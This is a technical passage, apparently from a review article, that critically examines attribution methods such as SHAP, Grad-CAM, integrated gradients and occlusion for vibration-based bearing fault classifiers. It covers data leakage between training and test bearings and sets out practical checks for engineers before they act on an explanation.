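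The four methods agreed on no sensor for two of the 19 problems. For the other 17, they agreed on 29 sensors in total, counting a sensor once for each problem. Four random rankings would agree on three or four, so the agreement is not due to chance. However, the 29 include only five different sensors, and either the main battery current or the temperature of the second cylinder head appears for 13 of the 17 problems. Wei and colleagues interpret the current as a general sign of engine condition. They may be right, but the methods are also similar enough to produce this pattern even if the current is not such a sign.

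Model-agnostic and model-specific methods can share a baseline. Wei and colleagues scaled every sensor from 0 to 1, so zero means the lowest reading in the data. Integrated gradients starts from zeros, and occlusion replaces a whole sensor with zeros. Suppose a classifier's fault score is the current plus twice the temperature. The current reads 0.9 in both healthy and faulty flights, and the temperature reads 0.1 in healthy flights and 0.3 in faulty ones. For a faulty flight, with zero as the baseline, both methods attribute 0.9 to the current and 0.6 to the temperature. With a healthy flight as the baseline, both attribute 0 to the current and 0.4 to the temperature. The methods agree in both cases because they are the same calculation for a weighted sum, but with the zero baseline they both rank the current first, even though it has nothing to do with the fault.

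Three of the four methods also have gradients in common. For cylinder compression problems, input gradients marked moments between 30% and 90% of the way through the flight, integrated gradients between 22% and 90%, and Grad-CAM between 33% and 100%. Occlusion, the only gradient-free method, marked moments between 0% and 9%. Because the other three all use gradients, their agreement is not independent evidence against occlusion. Wei and colleagues take occlusion's result as a sign that such faults could give early warning, but the comparison can't show whether occlusion is right. The ranges are also less precise than they look. Each method marks only the top tenth of moments, so most of a range covering 60% of the flight is unmarked.

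Wei and colleagues also do not explain how they obtained sensor scores from Grad-CAM. The network mixes all the sensors in its first layers, and the Grad-CAM map they define has a time axis but no sensor axis. If they combined the map with the input or its gradient, Grad-CAM's vote would partly repeat another method's.

Keeping only the sensors that all methods agree on can also discard the best evidence. For idling problems, integrated gradients ranked three exhaust-temperature sensors highest, with scores from 0.843 to 0.871, but the rule discarded all three. It kept only a voltage sensor that integrated gradients ranked fourth or fifth. The rule favours sensors that every method ranks fairly high over a sensor that one method, perhaps correctly, ranks first.

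Methods from the same family do not always agree. *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation* (2026) measured the overlap between the regions that Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP marked on blood-smear images, with 1 as a perfect match. LIME and SHAP overlapped least, at 0.54, although both usually work by altering the input. Grad-CAM's overlap was 0.63 with LIME and 0.57 with SHAP. In one detection, Grad-CAM marked a staining artefact at the edge of the picture, LIME marked the body of the parasite, and SHAP spread its scores widely.

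*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) suggests that Grad-CAM's maps may be consistent partly because they are smooth, since a low-resolution map spreads similar values over large areas. Two coarse maps of a vibration recording could likewise correlate well because each is one broad hump.

### A favourable case from manufacturing

In *Explainable AI-Driven Quality and Condition Monitoring in Smart Manufacturing*, Ahangar, Farhat and colleagues (2026) report much better agreement. They trained an image network to tell sound metal castings from defective ones and explained its decisions with Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, saliency maps and occlusion. All four methods highlighted surface defects such as blowholes and cracks, and covering the defect substantially lowered the network's confidence.

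The occlusion result is the strongest evidence because it shows the output changing and does not rely on gradients. The other three methods give weaker support. Ahangar and colleagues show the agreement in pictures but do not measure overlap. A blowhole is also often the sharpest edge on a smooth casting, so a simple edge detector might mark it without using the network. The researchers call the explanations "complementary, not definitive" and note that saliency maps picked up more background noise than Grad-CAM.

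This agreement did not involve SHAP, which Ahangar and colleagues applied to a separate model that detects abnormal machine sounds from seven features with 89% accuracy. The model is an isolation forest, a set of random trees that flags inputs unlike the normal data. In one abnormal recording, SHAP gave the most credit to RMS energy and the first cepstral coefficient, a summary of the spectrum's shape. These two features were also the furthest from their normal values, by 4.1 and 2.2 standard deviations. The match is reassuring but expected, because an isolation forest responds to unusual values and SHAP should therefore credit the most unusual features.

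The casting result may not carry over to vibration signals, because a blowhole is in one place while bearing impacts repeat. Occluding one impact out of twenty might barely change the output, so occlusion would score every moment near zero while Grad-CAM marked all the impacts. They would disagree even if the classifier was sound and both methods described it correctly. Occluding a whole frequency band, or all the impacts together, would allow a fairer comparison.

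Agreement between two methods is therefore most informative when they don't both rely on gradients or on the same replacement values for masked inputs. An example is Grad-CAM and a version of occlusion that replaces masked inputs with data from healthy recordings. The table below lists the methods that suit each kind of classifier and the error to expect.

| Type of classifier | Method that applies | Main likely error |
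|---|---|---|
| Decision trees on hand-made features | TreeSHAP | Credit shifts between overlapping features such as RMS and peak level |
| Nearest-neighbour model or support vector machine on hand-made features | KernelSHAP or permutation SHAP | Scores reflect unrealistic mixtures of features, and vary between runs when there are many features |
| Convolutional network ending in global average pooling and one dense layer | Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer | The map is too coarse to separate impacts or spectral lines |
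| Convolutional network that flattens its channels into one dense layer | HiResCAM at the last convolutional layer | The map is coarse; standard Grad-CAM may also mark regions the network ignored |
| Convolutional network with several dense layers | DeepSHAP or GradSHAP, checked with permutation SHAP on patches | Approximation errors in the first two; unrealistic inputs and wide patches in the check |
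| Recurrent network or transformer on raw signals | GradSHAP, or permutation SHAP on frequency bands | Blended or hybrid signals unlike any real recording |
| Sealed product or chain of several models | KernelSHAP or permutation SHAP on the final output | The filler drives the scores, and nobody can inspect the model to find out |

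## If an explanation points at the fault frequency, is the classifier sound?

A heat map or SHAP chart that marks a bearing's fault frequency does not prove that the classifier is sound, meaning that it will go on detecting faults in bearings that were not in its training data. Many fault-diagnosis studies end by arguing that such a match shows the explanation is right, and that engineers can therefore trust the classifier. This argument relies on two inferences, and either can be wrong even if the other is right. The first is that a plausible explanation is faithful, and the second is that a classifier that uses the fault frequency is sound.

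### Does a marked peak show that the classifier used it?

The weight test suggested that some attribution methods would mark a tall peak at BPFO even for a network with random weights, because the peak stands out in the input. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, measured how strong this tendency is on photographs. They collected 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the data. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped predict the label. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and the third had no watermarks.

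The networks trained on the first version used the watermark. Clark and colleagues measured AUROC, the chance that a network gives a random dog picture a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture. Guessing gives 50%. These networks scored 92% on test pictures with the same bias and 79% on pictures where the watermark carried no information. Networks trained on the evenly spread watermark scored 89% on both.

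A method that showed what a network had learned would therefore give the watermark far more credit in the biased networks. Clark and colleagues tried five methods, including integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP, and measured how much credit fell on the watermarked area relative to the rest of the picture. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in this measure, while whether the watermark had predicted the label in training explained at most 3%. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which does not use the network.

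The study did not include Grad-CAM or the model-agnostic form of SHAP, and the effect may be smaller or larger on spectra. A marked peak should reassure an engineer less if the method often marks that peak for classifiers that don't rely on it. Suppose half of all candidate classifiers rely on the BPFO peak, and the method marks the peak for 90% of those. If the method also marks it for 60% of the others, a marked peak raises the probability that the classifier relies on it from 50% to only 60%. If the method marks it for 5% of the others, the probability rises to 95%.

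### The Paderborn study

The best evidence for the argument comes from *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?*, which tested whether classifiers' explanations predicted their later performance. Decker and colleagues trained a convolutional network (CNN), a fully connected network (FCN) and an LSTM on 10,950 signals from the Paderborn bearings, all recorded at 1,500 revolutions a minute. About half the signals came from bearings with artificial damage to the outer ring. The main test used five other bearings, which had developed outer-ring faults in accelerated lifetime tests.

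The researchers computed attributions over the envelope spectrum and counted a frequency as informative if it lay within 2% of BPFO or one of its 10 harmonics. Write I for the set of informative frequencies and φ_i for the attribution at frequency i. The informative attribution share (IAS) is

IAS = Σ_{i in I} |φ_i| / Σ_{all i} |φ_i|

and the informative signal-to-noise ratio (ISNR), in decibels, is

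ISNR = 10 log₁₀ ( Σ_{i in I} φ_i² / Σ_{i not in I} φ_i² )

If the BPFO line scores 0.6 and 40 uninformative lines score 0.01 each, the IAS is 0.6/1.0, or 60%, and the ISNR is 10 log₁₀(0.36/0.004), or about 19.5 dB. Squaring shrinks small scores relative to large ones, so a noisy background lowers the ISNR less than it lowers the IAS. A negative ISNR means that the uninformative frequencies have more total squared attribution than the informative ones.

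Decker and colleagues averaged both scores over 200 training signals that each network had classified as faulty, and repeated this with integrated gradients, GradSHAP, SHAP and LIME. They also separated the faults that their envelope-analysis rule could detect from those it missed. On the detectable faults, the CNN's attributions agreed best with the textbook frequencies, followed by the LSTM's and the FCN's.

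| Network | Agreement with BPFO, detectable training faults | Faults found, training data | Faults found, genuine wear | Faults found, unseen speed | Correct alarms, unseen speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | Highest | 99.9% | 95.6% | 58.1% | 99.4% |
| LSTM | Middle | 99.3% | 81.4% | 52.4% | 99.6% |
| FCN | Lowest | 99.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 48.7% |

The agreement scores, which came from training data, ranked the networks in the same order as their results on genuine wear. Training accuracy could not have produced this ranking, because all three networks found over 99% of the training faults and the FCN found slightly more than the LSTM. The tendency to mark conspicuous peaks does not explain the ranking, since the researchers explained all three networks on nearly the same population of signals.

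### Limits of the Paderborn result

Three networks can be ranked in only six ways, so a meaningless score would produce the right order one time in six. Using four attribution methods does not change this, since all four explain the same three networks. The study also covers only one fault type on one test rig.

Both scores use the magnitudes of the attributions, so a network that treated the BPFO peak as evidence against a fault would score as well as one that treated it as evidence for a fault. The IAS is also hard to interpret on its own. For the bearing in the worked example, with a BPFO of 108 Hz, the 2% bands around BPFO and its harmonics add up to about 285 Hz. That is under 1% of the full range to 32,000 Hz, but 24% of the range below 1,212 Hz, where the bands end. Attributions scattered at random over that lower range would therefore give an IAS of about 24%.

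More seriously, the network with the best agreement missed 42% of the faults at the unseen speed of 900 revolutions a minute, more than the simple envelope rule missed. An agreement score computed at one speed cannot reveal this failure. In the worked example, BPFO is 90 Hz at 1,500 revolutions a minute and 54 Hz at 900. If a network learned to look for a peak at 90 Hz whatever the speed, its explanations would match the textbook frequency perfectly at the training speed, but it would miss the fault at 900.

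Agreement was low for all three networks at the new speed, but *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?* reports that it was higher for the CNN and the LSTM, whose alarms stayed accurate, than for the FCN. The link between agreement and accuracy is weaker than this suggests, because the researchers explained signals that each network had classified as faulty. About half of the FCN's alarms at this speed were false, so about half of its signals probably came from healthy bearings. Healthy bearings have no BPFO peak to mark, so the FCN's agreement would have been low whatever it had learned.

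For faults that the envelope rule missed, agreement was low and the ISNR was negative for every network. Decker and colleagues conclude that the networks detected these faults from other characteristics. That may be true, but part of the drop follows from the definitions. The rule misses a fault when little of the envelope's energy lies at BPFO, and a method that favours conspicuous peaks would assign little importance to BPFO in those recordings.

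If the networks did use other cues, the explanations cannot show whether those cues were good ones. A real fault might raise the energy in a resonance band without leaving a clear peak at BPFO, in which case the network would have found something the textbook rule overlooks. Or the network might have learned a shortcut, such as a trait of the way one bearing was mounted. The CNN's detection rate for genuine faults was about 20 percentage points higher than the rule's, so at least one fault in five was detected by the network but missed by the rule. The damaged bearings used in training were different ones, with artificial damage, which favours a real cue. However, all the bearings ran on the same rig, and the paper does not state whether the healthy recordings in training and testing came from different bearings. If they came from the same six, a network could have done well by recognising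 those six and calling everything else a fault.

### From a faithful explanation to a sound classifier

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a faithful explanation that marks the fault frequency does not show that the model works as the phenomenon works. Reliability measures how well the model's predictions match real outcomes, and faithfulness measures how well the explanation matches the model. Neither measures whether the model's workings match the machine's, however much either is improved. Evidence for that has to come from elsewhere, such as established theory or experiments on the phenomenon itself.

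This objection is weaker for bearings, because their geometry gives an independent theory of where the impacts should appear. An engineer also needs less understanding than a scientist does. Oh and Jin accept that a good record can justify belief in a model's predictions even if nobody knows how the model works. But the record has to come from cases like those in which people will use the model, and most published records for bearing classifiers do not come from such cases.

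### High scores on familiar bearings

In the Case Western Reserve data, experimenters cut a defect into a bearing and then recorded that bearing under several motor loads. Rosa, Braga and Silva (2024), in *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset*, explain that researchers usually either cut the recordings into short segments and split them at random into training and test sets, or train on some loads and test on others. Both methods put the same bearing in the training and test sets. Each combination of fault type, size and position also comes from a single bearing, so a network can label a segment correctly just by recognising the bearing. The data contain only one pair of healthy bearings, which makes it even harder to keep the training and test bearings separate.

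Rosa and colleagues cite two earlier attempts to reduce this data leakage. When Hendriks and colleagues divided the data by fault size instead of load, the accuracy of deep networks fell from 95% to 53%. Abburi and colleagues found that a simpler model's accuracy fell from 85.8% to 69.5%. But dividing the data differently also changes the training data, so some of the drop could come from training on a less varied set of bearings.

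Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, removed this ambiguity by training a network once and changing only the test data. For the Case Western data, they trained a convolutional network on three recordings, one for each fault type, and tested it on later parts of the same recordings, on the same bearings under other loads, and on different bearings. They did the same with Paderborn bearings that had worn out naturally, using far more recordings. The table gives the AUROC averaged over fault types.

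| Data and network input | Different bearings | Same bearings, new operating condition | Later part of the same recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case Western, raw signal | 63.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Case Western, frequency spectrum | 64.3% | 99.96% | 100.0% |
| Case Western, envelope spectrum | 63.9% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Paderborn, raw signal | 54.3% | 86.9% | 98.6% |
| Paderborn, frequency spectrum | 61.3% | 92.3% | 100.0% |
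| Paderborn, envelope spectrum | 77.0% | 87.8% | 100.0% |

Each row uses the same network, so the difference comes from the test alone. On the raw Paderborn signals, a network that seemed almost perfect on familiar recordings was barely better than guessing on new bearings. In a third data set, from the University of Ottawa, the gain from testing on bearings used in training was only 3 to 6 points, probably because each bearing was recorded both healthy and damaged, so recognising the bearing does not reveal the label.

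The networks in this experiment were not tuned and had only three training recordings, so Vieira and colleagues also tuned their models, trained them on 12 faulty Case Western bearings and tested them on others. The convolutional network reached 63% on raw signals, 71% on frequency spectra and 75% on envelope spectra. A random forest (a set of decision trees) reached 85% using hand-made features that included the heights of the envelope peaks at the fault frequencies.

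The practice remains common. Vieira and colleagues checked 18 papers on bearing diagnosis published in 2025. Eight split their data at random, nine split it by operating condition, and one did not describe its split. All 18 reported results above 94%.

Some newer studies specify what they held out for testing. In *When Labels Are Scarce*, Mallick and Choi (2026) trained models on about one second of labelled vibration per class and measured macro-F1, an average over classes that penalises both missed faults and false alarms. Their best score was 49% on Paderborn, with the test bearings kept out of training, and 23% on a data set whose test bearings had a different geometry. They reached 99% on another data set, where only the speed profile was held out. Scarce labels explain part of the low scores, and the data sets differ in difficulty, but the pattern fits the leakage experiments.

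### What a memorised bearing looks like on a map

A faithful explanation of a classifier that has memorised its bearings might expose the problem or look perfect, depending on which part of the signal identifies the bearing.

Vieira and colleagues simulated a case in which a flawed classifier would be easy to expose. It had 48 bearings, half of them faulty. Three features gave weak evidence of a fault, and each bearing also had its own strong feature that identified it but was unrelated to damage. No classifier could exceed 90.3% accuracy using only the fault features. Logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, exceeded that limit when the test included bearings from the training set, which it could do only by using the identity features. When trained on at least four bearings, it did worse than a shallow decision tree on new ones. A faithful attribution for the logistic regression would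 credit the identity features, and an engineer would immediately see that they made no sense as evidence of a fault.

In real vibration data, the signs of a fault are mixed with features specific to the individual bearing and machine. The housing, the mounting and the exact shape of the pit all affect the signal, and the pit's shape also changes the relative heights of the fault peaks. Suppose the only outer-race fault in the training set has envelope peaks of height 10 at 108 Hz and 6 at 216 Hz, and the classifier has learned to raise the alarm whenever the second peak is between 0.5 and 0.7 times as tall as the first. The ratio stays near 0.6 when the motor load changes, so the classifier passes any test on the same bearing. A new bearing with the same fault but peaks of 10 and 3 has a ratio of 0.3, so the classifier misses it.

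On the training bearing, with a healthy background in which both peaks are zero, SHAP gives each peak a score of 0.5 because the alarm needs both. All the credit falls on BPFO and its first harmonic, and the IAS is 100%. The explanation is faithful, since the classifier uses only those two peaks. A removal test would confirm this, because removing either peak cancels the alarm. The scores show which frequencies the classifier used, but not that it required one bearing's particular ratio between them.

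Vieira and colleagues found signs of memorisation in the internal features of a network trained on three Case Western bearings with defects 0.007 inches wide. The network separated the faults perfectly on those bearings at other loads, but on other bearings its AUROC was 94.8% for inner-race faults, 78.7% for ball faults and 53.9% for outer-race faults. For each fault type, they picked the 15 internal features with the largest weights and compared them across all the bearings. Recordings of the same bearing produced nearly the same pattern at all four loads, but other bearings with the same inner-race or outer-race fault often produced a different one. This suggests that the network had learned traits of the training bearings. An attribution map of a single recording could not have revealed this, because the evidence came from comparing bearings.

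### What Grad-CAM studies found in bearing networks

The bearing manufacturer SKF used Grad-CAM to examine what two networks had learned, with discouraging results. Liefstingh and colleagues trained the networks to sort Case Western spectrograms into 12 classes of fault type and size, with accuracies of 94.8% and 96.9%. The Grad-CAM maps marked horizontal bands at the rig's resonances, which an engineer could easily find plausible.

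To find out what in those bands mattered, the researchers edited the spectrograms in two ways. The first edit replaced every row with its average over time, which kept the energy at each frequency but erased the timing of the impacts. Accuracy hardly changed. The second scaled every row to the same energy, which kept the timing but removed the differences between frequencies. Accuracy collapsed, and the network could still partly recognize only a few classes. One of these was a 0.021-inch outer-race fault, a class the network also assigned, with high confidence, to a spectrogram of random noise.

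The collapse in accuracy on the scaled spectrograms is weak evidence by itself, because those inputs were unlike the training data. The unchanged accuracy after averaging over time is stronger evidence, because averaging removes the impact rate, and a network that relied on BPFO could not have kept its accuracy without it.

Liefstingh and colleagues repeated the experiment on SKF's own recordings of outer-ring defects between 0.1 and 8 mm long, from a different machine, and got the same result. Neither network ever identified the healthy bearing correctly in these recordings. When they grouped the Case Western maps of a given defect by pattern, the groups matched the sensor's position. They conclude that the networks had learned the frequency profile of each test setup, which would not carry over to another machine or even to another arrangement of the same one. They add that a defect can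 alter the resonances, so the profiles may contain some real information about damage.

Grad-CAM raised the suspicion in this case, and most of the evidence confirming it came from the edited inputs. Without the edits, a paper could have presented the same maps as evidence that the networks had found the resonance excited by the fault.

A study from another bearing manufacturer, NSK, is more encouraging. In *Evaluating the Influence of Time Domain Feature Distributions*, Yoshimatsu, Taguchi and colleagues trained a network to estimate the length of a flaked area, where metal has broken away from the inner race. Experts estimate this length from the time between the vibrations produced when a roller enters and leaves the area. The researchers took the Grad-CAM map from the fourth convolutional block, where each step covers 16 samples. That is fine enough to separate the two vibrations, which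 were about 376 samples apart in one example.

In that example the map marked both events, and the network estimated the flaked length at 0.72 of the spacing between rollers, against a true value of 0.77. When the researchers trained on some ranges of flaking size and tested on others, the average error rose from 0.039 to 0.239 of the roller spacing. In one example, the network estimated 0.24 against a true 0.08, and the map marked the roller's entry correctly but put the exit in the wrong place. The error on the map thus matched the error in the estimate, as it would if the explanation were faithful and useful.

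The maps were less informative about how the network would perform on a new bearing. The lowest average error, 0.039, came from a split in which recordings of the same two test pieces appeared in both the training and test data. When the network was trained on one piece and tested on the other, its error was 0.113 with 168 operating conditions in training and 0.265 with 52. The best result used about 176 conditions, so the amount of data does not explain the rise from 0.039 to 0.113, though one piece offers less variety than two. Yet one map from the network with an error of 0.113 was as convincing as the earlier ones, with both events marked. Yoshimatsu and colleagues had to locate the true events by hand, so they could check only a few maps.

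### Do attribution maps help people find shortcuts?

An engineer who suspects that a classifier relies on the cooling fan's hum can look for it on a frequency map, but a shortcut that nobody suspects is harder to find. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted artefacts in images, trained models that verifiably relied on them, and tested whether explanations would reveal this to someone who did not know what to look for. The explanations failed to do so, especially when the artefact was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution methods also indicated that models relied on an artefact when they did not. In vibration data, the counterpart of a blurred background might be a loosely mounted sensor, which changes the response over a wide range of frequencies and leaves no single peak to notice.

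An experiment with watermarked pictures of cats and dogs supports the same conclusion. In a well-known earlier study, researchers used an attribution method to show that a horse classifier relied on a photographer's watermark. Clark and colleagues applied the same method with the same settings to networks trained on pictures without watermarks, and it still highlighted the watermark. The biased networks could be distinguished from the others by their drop in performance on pictures where the watermark was uninformative.

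Studying many maps together may work better than judging them one at a time. According to *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), most research on shortcuts examines attributions image by image, without statistical tests over the whole data set. The paper proposes ranking blocks of each image by importance and testing whether the rankings differ between models. An older method, SpRAy, clusters many maps, much as Liefstingh and colleagues did, so that a recurring odd strategy stands out.

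Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, tested SpRAy on images under hard but realistic conditions, with little data and a shortcut present in almost every example. It struggled when the features were complex and when very few examples broke the pattern. They also found that methods that use explanations to correct a model generally outperformed methods that do not. The most consistent of the correction methods, counterfactual knowledge distillation, alters images just enough to change the model's decision and adds the altered copies to the training data, so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

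Delzer and Bender also found that when nearly all validation examples contain the shortcut, researchers cannot reliably tell which corrected model is best. Bearing data can have the same problem. If the cooling fan ran during every faulty recording on a rig, no held-out recording from that rig shows a fault with the fan off. Accuracy on those recordings therefore cannot show whether a model would detect such a fault, or which of two models would detect it better.

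## What should an engineer check before acting on an explanation?

Suppose a gearbox monitor reports an outer-race fault in a shaft bearing with 97% confidence. This is the bearing from the worked example, on a shaft turning at 30 Hz, so its BPFO is 108 Hz. The SHAP chart that comes with the alarm attributes most of the prediction to the envelope peak at 108 Hz. The engineer can stop the machine, schedule an inspection, ignore the alarm or have someone retrain the classifier.

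### What a mistake would cost

Suppose inspecting the bearing at the next planned pause costs 1 unit, stopping the line today costs 10, and a failure in service costs 50, though real figures vary from plant to plant. Skipping the inspection then makes sense only if the chance of a failure is below 1 in 50. An odd-looking explanation can rarely justify that much confidence that the bearing won't fail, because a classifier that relies on a fan's hum can still be right about this machine.

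Stopping today costs 9 units more than waiting for the pause, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of a failure before the pause exceeds about 18%. Neither SHAP nor Grad-CAM estimates that chance. A high score for the 108 Hz peak means that the peak strongly affected the classifier's output, which can happen with a small pit or a large one. The engineer has to judge severity from other evidence, such as how fast the vibration is growing.

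An explanation describes the classifier, so it is most directly relevant to deciding whether to retrain it. If the engineer trusts a false explanation, the plant may discard a good classifier or keep a bad one that repeats its error on every gearbox it monitors.

Naming the wrong fault can also send an operator looking for the wrong cause. Hofmann, Bründl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards transparent and data-driven fault detection in manufacturing*, classified crimped connections, in which a machine squeezes a metal terminal onto a wire. Of 324 test crimps, their model flagged 6 sound ones, which a factory would scrap, and passed 4 defective ones, which could be a safety risk. It gave another 3 defective crimps the wrong defect label.

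### Five checks

1. Run an envelope analysis on a fresh recording of several seconds, and measure the shaft speed at the same time. Four seconds of signal separate frequencies 0.25 Hz apart. Peaks at 108, 216 and 324 Hz make a false alarm unlikely, whatever the classifier did. The speed matters because the same three peaks would indicate an inner-race fault if the shaft had slowed to 20 Hz. A missing series does not clear the bearing, since the automatic envelope rule missed a quarter of the genuine faults in the Paderborn test.

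2. Write down exactly which method produced the chart. For SHAP, that means the version, the output it explains, the background recordings with their shaft speed, and the width of any patches. For Grad-CAM, it means the layer and whatever follows that layer in the network. This rules out misreading the question that the chart answers, which for SHAP changes with the background.

3. Repeat the calculation with another random seed, another sample of background recordings and another patch width. If the 108 Hz peak drops from first place to sixth, its rank was an accident of the settings. The repeats have to vary the settings. Amin (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, a thesis at the University of Strathclyde, ran SHAP 100 times on one case from a gas-turbine model and got the same ranking every time, while LIME's ranking varied. The model was a random forest, and TreeSHAP does no sampling on such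 models, so if Amin used that version, identical results were certain in advance.

4. Replace the highlighted frequencies with values from a healthy recording at the same speed, and note how far the fault score falls. Then change other frequencies, chosen at random, by the same amount of energy. If the highlighted set causes a larger fall than all of 20 random sets, chance alone would produce that result about once in 21 tries. This rules out a chart that merely marks the loudest part of the signal. The random sets also create unfamiliar signals, so the comparison partly allows for that effect. A small fall is harder to interpret, because the classifier may switch to the remaining harmonics. The engineer should therefore also remove the whole series at once.

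5. Compute the same chart for a copy of the network with random weights. For decision trees, which have no such weights, train a copy on shuffled labels. If the copy's chart also peaks at 108 Hz, the original chart is no evidence that the classifier learned anything about the fault. It may still be correct, because a recording of one damaged bearing can contain little else to mark.

When time is short, the engineer should start with the first check, because it is the only one that concerns the machine. The second and fifth are mostly needed once per classifier, and the supplier may have to do them. The third and fourth apply to each alarm that matters. None of the five checks shows whether the classifier works on bearings that were not in its training data, so the engineer should ask the supplier how it separated training from test bearings.

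The results combine as follows.

| Envelope analysis | Checks on the explanation | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Peaks at 108 Hz and its multiples | The chart marks 108 Hz and passes | Schedule the inspection and keep the classifier |
| Peaks at 108 Hz and its multiples | The chart fails | Schedule the inspection and disregard the chart |
| No clear peaks | The chart marks the 3,000 Hz resonance and passes | Measure again and inspect, since the classifier may have found a fault that the envelope rule misses |
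| No clear peaks | The chart marks a fan's hum and passes | Measure again with the fan off, and retrain if the alarm clears |
| No clear peaks | The chart fails | Measure again, and judge the alarm by the classifier's record on new bearings |

### What expert approval shows

Hofmann and colleagues combined SHAP with a removal test and the judgement of process experts. They studied crimping rather than rotating machinery, but the data are similar in kind, with each crimp giving a force curve of 500 points. Engineers divide the curve into four phases, in which the tool centres the terminal, rolls its flanks around the wire, compresses the joint and springs back. A random forest was 95.9% accurate at sorting the curves into sound crimps, crimps with missing strands and crimps that had caught the insulation. Hofmann and colleagues averaged the SHAP scores within each phase and coloured the curve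 by those averages.

Two process experts then looked at curves labelled with a defect and rated from 0 to 3 how strongly each phase indicates that defect. This is a good design because they rated the curves rather than the explanations, so the model's answer could not influence them. The table shows their ratings beside the average SHAP score per point. The last column multiplies that average by the number of points in the phase to give the phase's total credit.

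| Defect and phase | Expert ratings | SHAP per point (thousandths) | SHAP total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing strands: centring | 0 and 0 | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| Missing strands: rolling in | 0 and 1 | 1.96 | 0.15 |
| Missing strands: compression | 3 and 3 | 1.68 | 0.33 |
| Missing strands: springback | 0 and 0 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Caught insulation: centring | 0 and 0 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Caught insulation: rolling in | 3 and 2 | 0.90 | 0.07 |
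| Caught insulation: compression | 3 and 1 | 2.71 | 0.53 |
| Caught insulation: springback | 0 and 0 | 0.42 | 0.07 |

For missing strands, rolling in has the highest average SHAP score per point, but compression has the highest total, and both experts also ranked compression first. Compression lasts 2.6 times as long as rolling in, which the average doesn't reflect. The total seems the better summary because SHAP scores are meant to be added up. An expert who saw only the averages might have rejected a sound explanation.

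For caught insulation, the experts rated the rolling-in phase slightly higher than compression, while SHAP ranks compression much higher on either summary. Hofmann and colleagues still find overall agreement, because the effect can appear in either phase depending on the insulation's thickness. They also suggest that where the coloured curve marked phases that both experts had rated 0, the model may have found dependencies that people overlook. That may be true, but if agreement confirms the explanation and disagreement counts as extra insight, no result of the comparison could count against the explanation.

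In the removal test, every combination of one, two or three phases was blanked with each of three kinds of filler, and a new model was trained each time, 42 in all. Without the compression phase, accuracy fell to 86.1%. Removing any other single phase left it between 94.8% and 95.4%. Retraining avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs, since each model learns that the filler carries no information. But the accuracies are then those of the new models, not the original. Without the rolling-in phase, the new model made only about two more errors on the 324 test curves. The original model may have relied on that phase, if the new one learned to get the same information from compression.

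Testing three fillers also adds less evidence than it seems to, because zeros and random values gave identical accuracy in all 14 combinations. They probably matched because a retrained forest ignores any value that is the same in every curve.

Expert approval shows that an explanation uses terms the experts recognise and fits their understanding of the process, but not that the model worked that way. The two experts here also disagreed, with one rating the compression phase 3 and the other rating it 1 for the same defect. Their objections may be more useful than their approval, because an explanation that strongly marked the centring phase, which both rated 0, would give the engineer something specific to investigate.

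### Explanations for pump engineers

Amin could not find enough condition-monitoring specialists to judge the explanations, so the study compared the explanations with engineering rules. A model predicted the position of the thrust bearing in a set of power-plant feed-water pumps. This bearing takes the load along the shaft and moves as it wears. The inputs were the pump's flow and pressure and the bearing's previous position.

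Because SHAP plots are hard to read, Amin turned them into sentences stating whether each feature's value was high or low and whether it raised or lowered the prediction. Amin also placed coloured markers on the pump's performance curve, which pump engineers already know. A marker is red if the sum of the SHAP scores for that moment is positive, green if it is negative, and cyan if it is zero.

The display is familiar to its users, but its colours don't explain the model's predictions. SHAP scores always add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, so red means only that the model predicted a higher position than average. Any method whose scores had the same sum would give the same colours, however it divided that sum among the inputs. The average comes from the training data, so a pump that always ran badly would still get some green markers.

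To validate the colours, Amin classified the same data by whether the change in the pump's power consumption was above average, using the pump affinity laws, which relate a pump's speed to its flow, pressure and power. The two classifications agreed in 71.2% of cases. Two random colourings with equal shares of red and green would agree 50% of the time, and two with 75% green would agree 62.5% of the time, but the comparison does not correct for these proportions. The larger problem is that it tests whether the model's predictions follow power consumption, not whether SHAP identified the right features.

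### An output that physics can check

An engineer has to compare a SHAP chart with the fault frequency by eye. *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents the Diagnostic Evidence Network (DENet), which outputs an estimated fault frequency for this comparison, along with a fault class and the moments at which it detects impulses.

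In training, the target frequency was the theoretical value for the fault in a faulty recording and the shaft's rotation rate in a healthy one. Chen and colleagues also stretched or compressed half of the training signals in time and scaled the targets to match, so that the network could not just learn one fixed frequency for each class.

The engineer calculates the theoretical frequency of the fault class that DENet predicts, using the bearing geometry and shaft speed, and compares it with DENet's frequency estimate. If DENet predicts an outer-race fault in the worked example but estimates 150 Hz, the deviation is 42 Hz, and the diagnosis is worth checking again. The calculation needs an accurate shaft speed, because a 10% error in the speed would shift the theoretical value by about 11 Hz.

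Chen and colleagues tested whether large deviations indicate wrong diagnoses, using recordings from Paderborn and Jiangnan University in China. The table gives the AUROC for telling wrong diagnoses from correct ones. Softmax confidence is the probability the classifier assigns to its own answer.

| Warning signal | Paderborn, one speed | Jiangnan, three speeds |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency deviation | 0.970 | 0.871 |
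| Softmax confidence | 0.983 | 0.969 |
| Both combined | 0.984 | 0.971 |

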